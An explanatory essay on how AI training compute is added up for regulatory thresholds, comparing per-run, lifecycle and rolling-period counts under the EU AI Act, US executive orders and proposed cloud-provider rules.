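# Counting AI training compute per run, over a model's life, or over a rolling year

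## What training compute is and why rules add it up

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to make an AI model. Regulators set limits called compute thresholds, and a developer whose model passes one takes on extra duties, such as notifying an authority or testing the model for dangerous abilities. These rules also need to specify which computations to add together, because developers usually make a modern model in several computations over months, often with help from other models. For example, if a developer uses 8×10^24 operations on a first large training run and 3×10^24 on later training of the same model, neither amount alone passes a threshold of 10^25, but their sum, 1.1×10^25, does.

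### The unit and the stages of training

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP measures the amount of computation, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a total of 1.9×10^20 FLOP for one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, running for a week at its top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. Some rules use speed instead of amount. US Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, also required reports on computing clusters above a certain speed, whatever their owners did with them, which involved no adding up over time.

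An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. To train a language model, a computer takes in text as tokens (words or parts of words), predicts the next token, and shifts the parameters slightly to make a better prediction more likely. The pre-training run is the first large training run. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which give the Commission's reading of the EU's AI Act, describe it as the foundational run that builds the model's general capabilities from a large amount of data, and which smaller experimental runs may precede.

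Later training of the same model is called post-training. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller, selected set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a task, a person or program scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

When developers use synthetic data or distillation, some of the compute behind the new model also goes into a different one. Synthetic data is training data that an AI model produced. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Those outputs can include the probability the stronger model gave to each possible next word, as well as its finished text.

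Until recently, the later stages of training added little to the total. Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually took around 1% of pre-training compute, and the highest share they knew of was 14%, excluding one small robotics model. A year later, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) reported in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, a shift they said they would probably not have foreseen the year before. A rule that ignores post-training would leave out about a fifth of the total for a model like R1.

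### Two ways to estimate it

Nobody counts the operations one by one. Developers estimate them, either from the chips or from the model.

The estimate from the chips multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation, meaning the average share of that peak speed the chips reached. The Commission's example is a language model with one billion parameters, whose developer reported 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. Chip-hours already combine the number of chips and the running time, so the calculation doesn't need them separately. Multiplying by 3,600 converts the chip-hours to about 1.33×10^9 chip-seconds. At a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and a utilisation of 50%, the result is about 6.6×10^23 FLOP (the Commission prints 6.5×10^23).

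U is the main source of error in this formula. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models, so a careless guess can make the total wrong by a factor of three. H depends on precision, meaning how many digits the chip keeps for each number. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision.

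The estimate from the model needs no information about chips:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trained on. For each token, the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out from the error how to adjust the parameters, which gives the 6. The Commission's example is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, so its training compute is 6 × 3.8×10^9 × 3.3×10^12, or about 7.5×10^22 FLOP. The formula suits large models of the standard "dense" design, in which every parameter takes part in every step. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, P should include only the active ones.

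Developers may use either approach under the Commission's guidelines, so long as they believe the figure is within 30% of the truth.

The second formula also shows why regulators prefer compute to model size. Another of the Commission's examples has only 600 million parameters, less than a sixth as many as the 3.8-billion model, but training it on 36 trillion tokens took an estimated 1.3×10^23 FLOP, about 1.7 times as much as the larger model. One reason the Commission gives for using compute is that it combines model size and quantity of data in a single figure.

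### Why compute serves as a trigger

A regulator deciding which models to examine would ideally measure how dangerous they are, but that is hard, and impossible before a model exists. Training compute can be estimated earlier. Large runs are expensive and take planning, so a developer has to work out beforehand how many chips it needs and for how long. The European Commission therefore expects developers to estimate the total before they start the large pre-training run. Once a developer knows it will cross the EU threshold, it must notify the Commission within two weeks, even if training has not finished.

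Outsiders can also check compute, at least in principle, because whoever operates the chips knows how many ran and for how long without seeing the model's design or training data. In practice this check hardly exists yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the compute rules in every jurisdiction it covers, including the EU and the United States, rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent way to verify them.

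The main argument for counting compute is that it has correlated with capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used in pre-training and how well a model predicts text. Models that predict text better have also tended to perform better on other tasks, although how closely compute still tracks dangerous abilities is disputed. This link also makes compute hard to game as a measure, because a developer that uses less of it with the same methods gets a weaker model. With a limit based on test scores, a developer could tune its model to score below the limit and lose little.

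Cost comes into it too. Since compute is expensive, a high threshold leaves small companies and universities alone.

Heim and Koessler, who defend the use of training compute in regulation, call it a very crude proxy for risk, because compute correlates only imperfectly with predictive performance, predictive performance with capability, and capability with risk. They want thresholds to serve as a first filter that picks out models for closer testing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly says that if lawmakers use compute thresholds at all, these may work best as a low-cost initial screen. Training compute totals also leave out compute used after training, however they are added up. Developers can get more ability out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or try a question many times, and Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the main threshold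 regimes place no duties on that later use of compute.

### The usual threshold levels

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, though it may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission also uses a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, as a rough sign that a model able to generate language, images or video is general-purpose. The 3.8-billion-parameter model above falls just short of 10^23 FLOP, and the H100 example is well over it.

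The US training compute threshold is 10^26 operations. Executive Order 14110 brought it into federal policy by requiring developers of models above it to notify the government and share safety test results. The order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump later revoked the order, but several US laws use the same 10^26 threshold.

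The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP is ten times the European one of 10^25. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark estimated the cost of reaching each at early-2024 prices, assuming H100 chips at two dollars an hour, 8-bit numbers and 40% utilisation. Reaching 10^26 took about 35 million chip-hours, or $69 million, which he raised to $104 million to allow for failed runs and other problems. Reaching 10^25 cost a tenth as much. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which Erben and colleagues put at roughly 3.8×10^25 FLOP of pre-training, is over the European threshold and under the American one.

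### Who has to count

The obvious party to count training compute is the developer, the organisation that trains the model (EU law calls it the "provider"). It knows its own runs, chips and data, and can use either formula.

The other is the cloud provider, a company that rents out computing capacity. Many developers train on rented chips, and the cloud provider sees how much each customer uses. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government adopt a scheme modeled on the rules that make banks verify who their clients are. Cloud providers would identify customers whose use passes a compute threshold, keep records on them and report the high-risk ones. Egan and Heim argued that measuring use should not be difficult, since cloud providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into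 operations.

Due diligence tiers determine how closely such a scheme checks each customer, with stricter checks for customers that use more compute. A small customer might only have to prove its identity, while a very large one might have to explain who owns it and what it is training. Banks apply similar "enhanced due diligence" to risky clients, which *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) offers as an example for cloud providers. More recent proposals tie the checks to a period of time. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) suggest examining customers who buy more than a certain number of restricted chips within 12 months, or who use more than a certain number of chip-hours in a quarter.

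These triggers apply to a customer over a period of time, not to a particular model. A cloud provider can see that a customer has used a million chip-hours since January, but it usually can't tell whether those hours produced one model or five.

### Three counts, four questions

Laws and proposals count training compute in three ways. A per-run count compares each training run with the threshold separately. A lifecycle count sums all the compute that contributed to one model at every stage of its development. A rolling-period count sums all the compute that one developer or customer used in the most recent period of a fixed length, such as the past twelve months.

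But calculating a total takes more than a one-sentence definition. The person counting also has to know whose compute and which activities to include, and when the count starts and ends.

| | Per-run count | Lifecycle count | Rolling-period count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose compute? | Whoever carries out the run | Everyone who contributed to the model, unless the rule stops at one developer | One developer or one cloud customer |
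| Starting when? | At the first step of the run | At the earliest work that counts towards the model | Twelve months ago, if that is the period |
| Ending when? | At the last step of the run | When development of the model ends | Today |
| Which activities? | Training within the run | Whatever the rule treats as contributing to the model | All computing in the period, or only training |

When a second organisation is involved, it is no longer obvious whose compute to count. A modifier, an organisation that further trains someone else's model, may use very little compute itself on a model that already took a great deal to train. A customer can also divide its work among several cloud providers and look small to each of them. Egan and Heim therefore wanted cloud providers to cooperate with one another and with the government.

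A model's start and end dates are harder to set than a rolling period's, because small experiments come before the large run and developers go on training models after release. Heim and Koessler object to lifecycle totals partly because many organisations repeatedly fine-tune the same pre-trained model, and measuring compute again each time would be a heavy burden.

Experts disagree most about which activities to include. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly contributes to updating the final model's parameters, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but excludes failed experiments and most synthetic data generation. The Commission goes further and asks developers, as a general rule, to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

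## Counting each training run separately

A per-run count compares each training run with the threshold and ignores everything outside that run. If a model went through runs that used C₁, C₂, … Cₙ operations, and the threshold is T, the rule applies when the largest run is above T:

max(C₁, C₂, … Cₙ) > T

Under this method, the developer never adds runs together, so the result depends on what counts as one run. Engineers use "run" for anything from a ten-minute test to months of pre-training. The closest thing to a legal definition is in US federal documents from 2023 and 2024, none of which is in force.

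### How the US government described a run

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) applied its reporting threshold to models, requiring companies to report on "any model that was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. The order did not specify whether that quantity covered one run or several. Since fine-tuning is also training, the plainer reading is that all runs count toward the total, which is closer to a lifecycle count.

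The phrase "training run" appears in a different part of the order, about cloud computing, where it referred to a foreign customer renting American computing capacity to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Even there, the provisional figure of 10^26 applied to the model, which also had to be trained on a very large cluster in a single data center.

The Commerce Department then wrote two proposals to carry out the order. One, published in the Federal Register (2024) in January, would require cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and report any deal that could lead to the training of a model with dangerous cyber abilities. It defined a training run as any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power. Each report would give the estimated number of operations in the run and its expected start and completion dates. The proposal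 contained no compute threshold, because the Department meant to set the technical criteria in later rules.

The September proposal, also in the Federal Register (2024), applied to developers and made the training run the unit counted. A US company would have had to notify the Department if it was conducting, or planned within six months to conduct, "any AI model training run" of more than 10^26 operations. The Department repeated its January definition and added that training includes fine-tuning techniques such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, so a reinforcement learning run above 10^26 operations would have triggered a notice by itself. The Department left open whether a pre-training run and a later fine-tuning run of the same model could add up to one reportable run.

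The Department seems not to have considered counting by run a change from the order. Its commentary on the September proposal refers to companies with "models" above the threshold, while the rule refers to runs. The choice made little practical difference in 2024. The Department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and computing clusters, and later training was usually a small part of a model's total compute.

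President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By then the Department had used it once, sending a mandatory survey in January 2024 to companies it believed were developing large models. Neither proposal appears to have become law. In late 2024 the policy database AGORA listed the developer proposal as not finalized, and in March 2025 AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* listed the cloud proposal the same way. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* records no step on the cloud proposal after public comments closed in April 2024. That proposal's reports on training runs were based on the order Trump revoked, though its identity checks were based partly on an older order from January 2021.

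Federal policy has since moved to other triggers. Trump's June 2026 order uses a classified benchmark of cyber abilities to decide which models it covers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Under the Federal Register text, the director of the National Security Agency makes that decision and developers take part voluntarily. A November 2026 rule on remote access to chips applies to cloud computing, but its license requirement depends on whom a data center serves. The rule covers chips in data centers that supply "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China and some other countries, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

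### Where one run ends and the next begins

The Commerce Department's definition settles which activities count as training, but not where one run ends and another begins. Neither proposal addressed merged models or training that has no end. The phrase "any process" could cover a model's whole history or only a single session on the chips.

A workable definition of a run is a chain of updates to one set of parameters within one stage of training (pre-training, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning), however often it stops and restarts. Defining a run as one uninterrupted session is too narrow, because a power cut would end it. Defining it as any chain of updates in which each step starts from the parameters the last step left is too broad, because fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained parameters and would belong to the same run as pre-training. The per-run count would then become a lifecycle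 count.

A run that pauses and restarts is easy to classify as a single run. Something usually fails when thousands of chips work together for weeks, so developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model in its current state, and resume from the latest one. If a pre-training run uses 6×10^25 FLOP, stops for a week, and then uses another 5×10^25, it counts as one run of 1.1×10^26 FLOP. If pausing ended a run, a developer could stay under any threshold by pausing often enough.

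When a failure interrupts a training run, the chips have to redo any work they did after the last checkpoint. An estimate from chip-hours includes the lost work, because the chips did run, but an estimate from parameters and tokens leaves it out unless the developer counts the repeated tokens twice. The difference should usually be small compared with the 30% margin of error that the European Commission allows.

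Extending a run with more data is a harder case. Say a developer finishes pre-training at 9×10^25 FLOP, tests the model, and three months later spends another 2×10^25 on newer text. The parameters carry over and the task is still to predict the next token, so this is one run of 1.1×10^26 FLOP. But the run crosses the threshold months after the developer thought it was over. The Commerce Department came closest to addressing this in an example in its cloud proposal. An American company agrees to train a model for a foreign one, and the planned model falls outside the rule. After training begins, changes to the procedure give the company reason to believe the model will meet the criteria, so the deal becomes reportable. An extension could work the same way, with the reporting duty starting when the developer decides to continue.

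There is also no clear technical line between fine-tuning and an extension of pre-training. Much fine-tuning uses the same task as pre-training, predicting the next token, on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. Further training on medical textbooks could count as either more pre-training or a fine-tune for medicine. To decide, a regulator would have to look at the quantity of data or the developer's purpose, and the developer has some freedom in describing its purpose.

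Parallel branches raise the question of what to add. Suppose a developer trains a model to 6×10^25 FLOP and copies it. It trains one copy on computer code and the other on scientific papers, at 3×10^25 FLOP each, then averages the two sets of parameters into a single model. Either branch, traced back to the beginning, comes to 9×10^25 FLOP. All the work that shaped the merged model comes to 1.2×10^26. (Adding the two histories gives 1.8×10^26, but that counts the shared beginning twice.)

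The better figure is 1.2×10^26 FLOP, because merging two branches at the end is much like ordinary training, where many chips process different pieces of data at each step and then combine their adjustments. Nobody calls each chip's share a separate run, and the branches differ mainly in combining less often. The definition of a run therefore has to include any copies that later merge back into the same parameters. If the developer instead releases the two copies as separate models, each has used 9×10^25 FLOP and stays under the threshold.

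The definition fails when training never formally ends. A developer might train a model with 8×10^25 FLOP, then continue training it on new data every week, using 10^24 FLOP each time. The total would pass 10^26 in the twenty-first week, although the model may be barely more capable than it was in the twentieth, and the total would keep growing as long as the updates continued. The cloud proposal called for a completion date, which this run doesn't have. A regulator could close the run at each release, but then the developer would choose when the count resets. It could instead close the run after a fixed time, but then it would be counting compute over a period.

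### Notice before training starts

Despite these difficulties, counting a large run separately is useful because its developer plans its size in advance. Once the developer has chosen the number of parameters (P) and training tokens (D), it can calculate the compute as 6 × P × D and report it to a regulator before training starts. Some precautions are only useful at that stage. Heim and Koessler give the example of security, since a developer that knows a run will be large can protect the model from theft during training.

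The Commerce Department designed its developer proposal around such early notice. Companies would send notices on the fifteenth of January, April, July and October, each covering the following six months. The Department would then send questions on topics including security and safety test results, and companies would have 30 days to answer. The duty to notify can also arise before training ends under the EU's lifecycle count.

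However, a company that files quarterly notices could decide on a large run and finish it between two of them. Clark estimates that 10^26 FLOP takes 35 million chip-hours, or about 73 days on 20,000 H100 chips. A company that decided on such a run on April 20 and started on May 1 would finish around July 13, two days before its next notice was due. Few companies plan a run of that size in eleven days, but one that already owned the chips could quickly enlarge a smaller run.

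Counting a single run also produces one compute figure and one pair of dates. The developer can check its estimate against the log of one job, without looking up old experiments or asking other companies what they did to the model. This count suits cloud providers too, at least when they know what the customer is doing. The cloud proposal would give a provider 15 days to report once it knew of a reportable deal. The Department gives an example of who reports when several companies are involved. If a company trains a model on equipment housed in someone else's building, the company that does the training reports the run.

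### Dividing a project into smaller runs

The main weakness of the per-run count is that a developer can divide one project into several runs, each below the threshold. Suppose it wants to use 1.8×10^26 FLOP for pre-training. It could stop at 9×10^25, declare the run finished, and start a "new" run from the saved parameters for the other 9×10^25. The definition above counts this as a single run, so splitting it doesn't avoid the threshold. But the regulator has to find out that the second job started from the first job's parameters. A cloud provider usually can't see that, especially if the developer rents from a different company for the second half. The Department's cloud proposal covers arrangements designed to evade the rule, but its developer proposal has no such clause.

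This can happen without any cheating, because developers normally build models in stages. A developer could use 9×10^25 FLOP for pre-training, 6×10^25 for reinforcement learning and 10^25 for fine-tuning, for a total of 1.6×10^26, and each stage would be a separate run on any sensible definition. Lowering the threshold would help, but it would also catch smaller models. To catch a project divided into n equal runs, a regulator has to divide the threshold by n, which also brings in models that used only an nth of the compute in total.

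Compute is hard to game, which is a good argument for a rule that counts all the compute that goes into a model. The argument doesn't support counting each run separately, because a developer can split its training into more runs without reducing the total compute.

### Heim and Koessler's case for counting only pre-training

Heim and Koessler would count only each model's large pre-training run. This is narrower than a per-run count, which would also include a later reinforcement learning run that passed the threshold on its own. Their approach avoids most of the difficulty of deciding where runs begin and end, though a regulator would still need to distinguish extended pre-training from fine-tuning.

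One argument for counting each training run separately starts from the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its pre-training compute alone. Proponents argue that no comparable law relates performance to the sum of pre-training compute and all compute used afterward, so a threshold on that sum has no empirical basis.

The lack of a law for the sum is a reason to treat the sum with caution, but it doesn't show that later training is unimportant. Heim and Koessler accept that later training can improve a model's abilities a great deal. After their paper, in September 2024, OpenAI introduced its o1 model and reported that performance kept improving as it put more compute into reinforcement learning. A pre-training count would give the same figure for two models with identical pre-training, even if one had gone through far more reinforcement learning and was much better at mathematics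 or hacking. Heim and Koessler foresaw that pre-training might come to matter less, and expected any such shift to be gradual.

They also argue that later training is too small to affect the total much, but that depends on its share. If later training makes up a share q of a model's total compute, leaving it out changes whether the model passes a threshold T only when its pre-training compute falls between (1 − q) × T and T. With a threshold of 10^25 and the 1% share that Heim and Koessler considered usual, this affects only models between 9.9×10^24 and 10^25. At the roughly 20% that Erben and colleagues reported for DeepSeek's R1, the range starts at 8×10^24. If a developer uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, it starts at 5×10^24, and a model can use almost twice the threshold in total without being counted as passing it. The claim was reasonable for the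 models of early 2024, but it gets weaker as reinforcement learning's share grows, and a rule that leaves reinforcement learning out gives developers an extra reason to move compute there.

Heim and Koessler's practical argument is that measuring compute again after every fine-tune would be burdensome. If each fine-tune changed the official total, each might need a new report and new safety tests, and the number of regulated companies would grow enormously. They prefer to account for later training when the model is tested, by having testers fine-tune it and use other enhancements to find out what it can do at its best. They want these tests repeated periodically or when a modified version amounts to a new family of models.

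This works for models that pass the threshold, but a model whose pre-training falls just below it may never reach the testers, however much reinforcement learning follows. The objection about burden is also much stronger for other companies' fine-tunes than for the developer's own later training. Before release, the original developer runs its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on chips it pays for, and it can add their compute to the pre-training figure once. Repeating reports and safety tests is more expensive, but a regulator can require new ones only after a substantial change, as Heim and Koessler suggest for testing.

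## Adding up compute over a model's life

Where a per-run count looks only at the largest run, a lifecycle count adds together all the stages that belong to the model, so the rule applies when

C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ > T

Under this count, the developer whose three stages each stayed under 10^26 is over the threshold, at 1.6×10^26, and splitting the work into more runs doesn't change the sum. But the developer needs to know which stages count toward the total and when to stop adding. The EU addresses these questions in an article of the AI Act, a recital and a set of guidelines, and the three don't quite match.

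### The article and the recital

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The threshold applies to "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it finds the model's capabilities or impact equivalent.

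The word "cumulative" means developers can't compare each run with the threshold separately, but the article doesn't list which computation to add up. For that they have to turn to recital 111. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before a law's articles. Courts use them to interpret the law, but they create no duties. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* page, the total includes the compute behind any work meant to make the model more capable "prior to deployment". The recital's examples are fine-tuning, pre-training and the generation of synthetic data.

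This test depends on the developer's purpose, which produces some odd results if taken literally. A fine-tuning run meant to improve the model's mathematics would count even if it failed. Fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests might not count, because its purpose is to restrict what users can get out of the model.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) count compute based on its contribution to the model rather than its purpose. As a general rule, they include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, in particular any that directly contributes to updating its parameters. The refusal training counts because it changes the parameters. The failed mathematics run also counts, unless the developer discarded the result and went back to an earlier copy of the model.

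### Where a model's life begins and ends

Developers constantly rework their models. They merge copies, compress them to cut running costs and train smaller models on their outputs, so it is often unclear where one model stops and another starts. The Commission therefore defines a model broadly. A model's life begins at the start of the large pre-training run, and any later development that builds on that run belongs to the same model, as long as it is done by or on behalf of the original developer.

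A company might release a chatbot model in March, an improved version in June and a version trained for harder reasoning in September, all from one pre-training run. Under the guidelines these are one model with one running total, even if the company sells them under three names. A new pre-training run starts a new model, with a total that starts from zero. When a modifier does the further training, the Commission instead compares the modifier's compute with a third of the original model's.

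The total can include compute used before the model's life begins. If the developer uses another model to write private training data for the pre-training run, the compute used to write that data belongs in the total. Developers can usually leave out the small experimental runs that come before the large run, for reasons given below.

The guidelines set no end date for the count. The Commission treats a model as the same model throughout its development, time on the market and use. A developer therefore has to keep its compute records for as long as it continues to train the model.

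The broad definition also leaves one common case unsettled. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 6×10^24 FLOP and makes two copies. It trains one copy on computer code and the other on scientific papers, using 3×10^24 FLOP for each, and releases both. Each product took 9×10^24 FLOP in total, just under the EU threshold. But under this definition, all later work by the same developer belongs to the same model, so on a literal reading the two products are one model that took 1.2×10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold.

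The rule on contribution supports the lower figure, because training on code did not improve the science version. The Commission gives an example of copies that a developer merges back together, in which the compute used for each set of parameters counts, but none of copies that stay separate. The lower figure seems to me a more sensible measure of what either product can do, though the higher one follows the Commission's definition more closely.

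### Compute used after release

Recital 111 refers to activities "prior to deployment", while under the guidelines a model's life continues after release. The difference matters to any developer that keeps training a released model. Suppose a model has used 9×10^24 FLOP at release, and the developer then uses 3×10^23 FLOP a month on further reinforcement learning. The total passes 10^25 in the fourth month, at 1.02×10^25, but only if compute used after release counts.

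A developer could argue that the count should stop at release. The recital is part of the Act, while the guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation. The Commission also quotes the recital's sentence to explain "cumulative", without saying that the time limit doesn't apply. And the guidelines' section on a model's life mostly concerns other duties, such as updating documentation and continuing to assess risks, which could last for years without the compute total changing.

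The guidelines support continuing to count compute after a model's release. Under the notice rules, a developer whose estimate is below the threshold must monitor its actual and expected compute "throughout the model's entire lifecycle", so that it knows if and when the total has met the threshold. This requirement would make little sense if the total were fixed at release. The general rule on which compute contributes to the total also has no cut-off at release.

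This is also compatible with the law. Article 51(2) has no time limit, and the recital describes what the total "includes", so the total may cover other things too. "Prior to deployment" can also apply to each version, since a developer trains an update before releasing it. The phrase would then mainly exclude the compute a model uses to answer customers' questions. But the guidelines don't bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A developer that relied on the narrower reading would risk the Court agreeing with the Commission.

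### What developers may leave out

The guidelines list compute that "need not" be counted, so a developer may include it if separating it is too much trouble. The list covers some compute used for other models, including the training of the stronger model in distillation. The Commission says the list may change as technology does.

| Activity | In the EU total? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | They update the model's parameters |
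| Evaluations and red-teaming | Need not be | They diagnose the model without improving it |
| Exploratory research | Need not be | It helps only through what people learn from it |
| Failed experiments in generating data | Need not be | The developer discards the results, so only the lesson remains |
| Training a reward model | Need not be | The Commission gives none |
| Recomputing activations | Need not be | It saves memory and adds no capability |

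Evaluations test what a model can do, and red-teaming looks for ways to make it misbehave. Leaving out the compute they use keeps the total close to the compute that made the model capable. It also avoids discouraging safety tests, since each one would otherwise push a developer closer to the threshold. The exclusion covers only "purely diagnostic" work, so if the developer then trains the model on the failures that red-teamers found, that training counts.

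Leaving out exploratory research is harder to justify, because it can make a model much better. A developer might run hundreds of small experiments to find a more efficient training method, then use the method in the large run. The experiments contributed to the model's capabilities, but only through what people learned from them, since none of that compute changed the final model's parameters. Excluding the experiments is also more practical, because one discovery may improve every model the company builds afterwards, and no obvious formula would divide the compute among them.

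The same principle helps with an abandoned training run, which the Commission's list doesn't mention by name. If a developer stops a pre-training run at 4×10^24 FLOP because the model has stopped improving, fixes the fault and starts again with fresh parameters, it can leave out the first run's compute, because that run helped only by revealing the fault. If the developer instead resumes from a copy saved at 3×10^24 FLOP, that 3×10^24 counts because the final model's parameters were trained from that copy. The developer can leave out the last 10^24.

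The wording about lessons "learnt by humans" may become hard to apply as research is automated. Software can already search through training settings automatically and pass the best ones to the large run. If an AI system designs the experiments, reads the results and changes the training method, it is unclear whether the exclusion still applies. A developer could reasonably argue that it covers lessons whoever learns them. A regulator could answer that this compute contributed to the model's capabilities without any person learning from it, so the general rule applies.

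A reward model is a separate model that scores attempts during reinforcement learning, and a value function predicts how well an attempt will turn out. Developers may exclude the compute used to train these helpers. The exclusion doesn't mention the compute used to run them. That compute is used on every scored attempt and contributes to the main model's updates, so it should probably count under the general rule.

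Training chips can save memory by discarding some activations, the intermediate results of a model's calculations, and recomputing them when they are needed to work out how to adjust the parameters. Two developers could train identical models, and the one with less memory would use more operations. An estimate based on chip-hours includes this extra work, so the developer would have to subtract it.

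The Commission uses a narrower total for its general-purpose threshold of 10^23 FLOP, counting only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. If training a model takes 8×10^22 FLOP and generating private training data for it takes another 4×10^22, the model stays under the threshold, although the broader method would put it at 1.2×10^23. A developer may therefore need two totals for one model.

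### When the developer must notify the Commission

Developers' estimate before pre-training should cover the model's total training compute, including the later stages they plan. If the estimate meets the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. If it doesn't, they keep tracking the compute they have used and expect to use.

For example, a developer plans 7×10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 2×10^24 of reinforcement learning. The total is 9×10^24, so the developer files nothing. Three months in, reinforcement learning is going well and managers approve another 2×10^24. The expected total is now 1.1×10^25, and the two weeks for filing a notice start when the developer knows this, even if the extra training won't start for a month. Under the guidelines, a notice can be due once it is reasonably foreseeable that the model is likely to reach the threshold.

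The notice must give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3×10^25 FLOP, and describe how the developer estimated it. Developers submit the notice through EU SEND, a secure document-submission system, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page.

The developer can argue in the same notice that its model is an exception. It might submit test results, or forecasts of them, to show that the model won't match the most advanced models. The burden of proof is on the developer, and the extra duties apply while the Commission considers the case. Safety measures don't count at this stage, because the Commission treats a dangerous model with good safeguards as one that still poses systemic risk. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again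 if the facts change substantially.

This procedure reduces one problem with counting compute over a model's whole life. A model that gradually passes 10^25 through monthly updates may by then be much less capable than the newest systems. The standard for "high-impact" changes over time, and the Commission will consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold, along with its test results. The developer of the model at 1.02×10^25 would have a decent case, but would still have to notice that the model had crossed the threshold and make the argument.

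If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate its model anyway and fine the developer. Fines for breaking the rules on general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2, 2026. Its AI Office, which supervises these models, sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their extra duties.

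### The threshold and the guidelines in 2026

The threshold was still 10^25 in the version of Article 51 consolidated as of July 27, 2026. That version includes the Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 law that amended the AI Act, mainly by delaying the rules for high-risk systems. The law firm Paul, Weiss lists no change to the compute threshold in its summary of the amendments.

The Commission could change the figure without a new act of Parliament. Article 51(3) requires it to amend the thresholds by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update. The Commission had not committed to one. Two months earlier,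 an internal note had listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026).

The review may be continuing, but it doesn't appear to be at the top of the agenda for the Act's panel of independent scientific experts. The topics for in-depth discussion at the panel's November 23 meeting were evaluations and several kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

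The guidelines also appear unchanged. The Commission's page dates them July 18, 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives dates in April and July 2026, but the content it describes matches the 2025 text, so the dates are probably a mistake. The Commission can revise the guidelines more easily than the threshold in the Act, and it changed a number in them between the draft and final versions. According to the comparison in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the figure for general-purpose models rose from 10^22 FLOP in the 2025 consultation draft to 10^23 in the final version.

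If the threshold stays at 10^25 under a lifecycle count, models with the same pre-training compute as before will pass it as developers put more compute into reinforcement learning. Some of them will be more capable because of that training, which is the reason for counting it. But over time a fixed threshold also covers models further and further behind the most advanced ones, and the extra compute speeds this up.

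### Fine-tuning under American laws

American laws that use a compute threshold need to say whether later training counts toward it, for the same reason the EU does. Otherwise, like Executive Order 14110, they leave unclear whether the threshold applies to one training run or to all of a model's runs combined.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million. It did not specify whether to add fine-tuning compute to that of the original run. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amendments closely followed California's SB 53, which suggests that New York, like California, now counts compute from later training.

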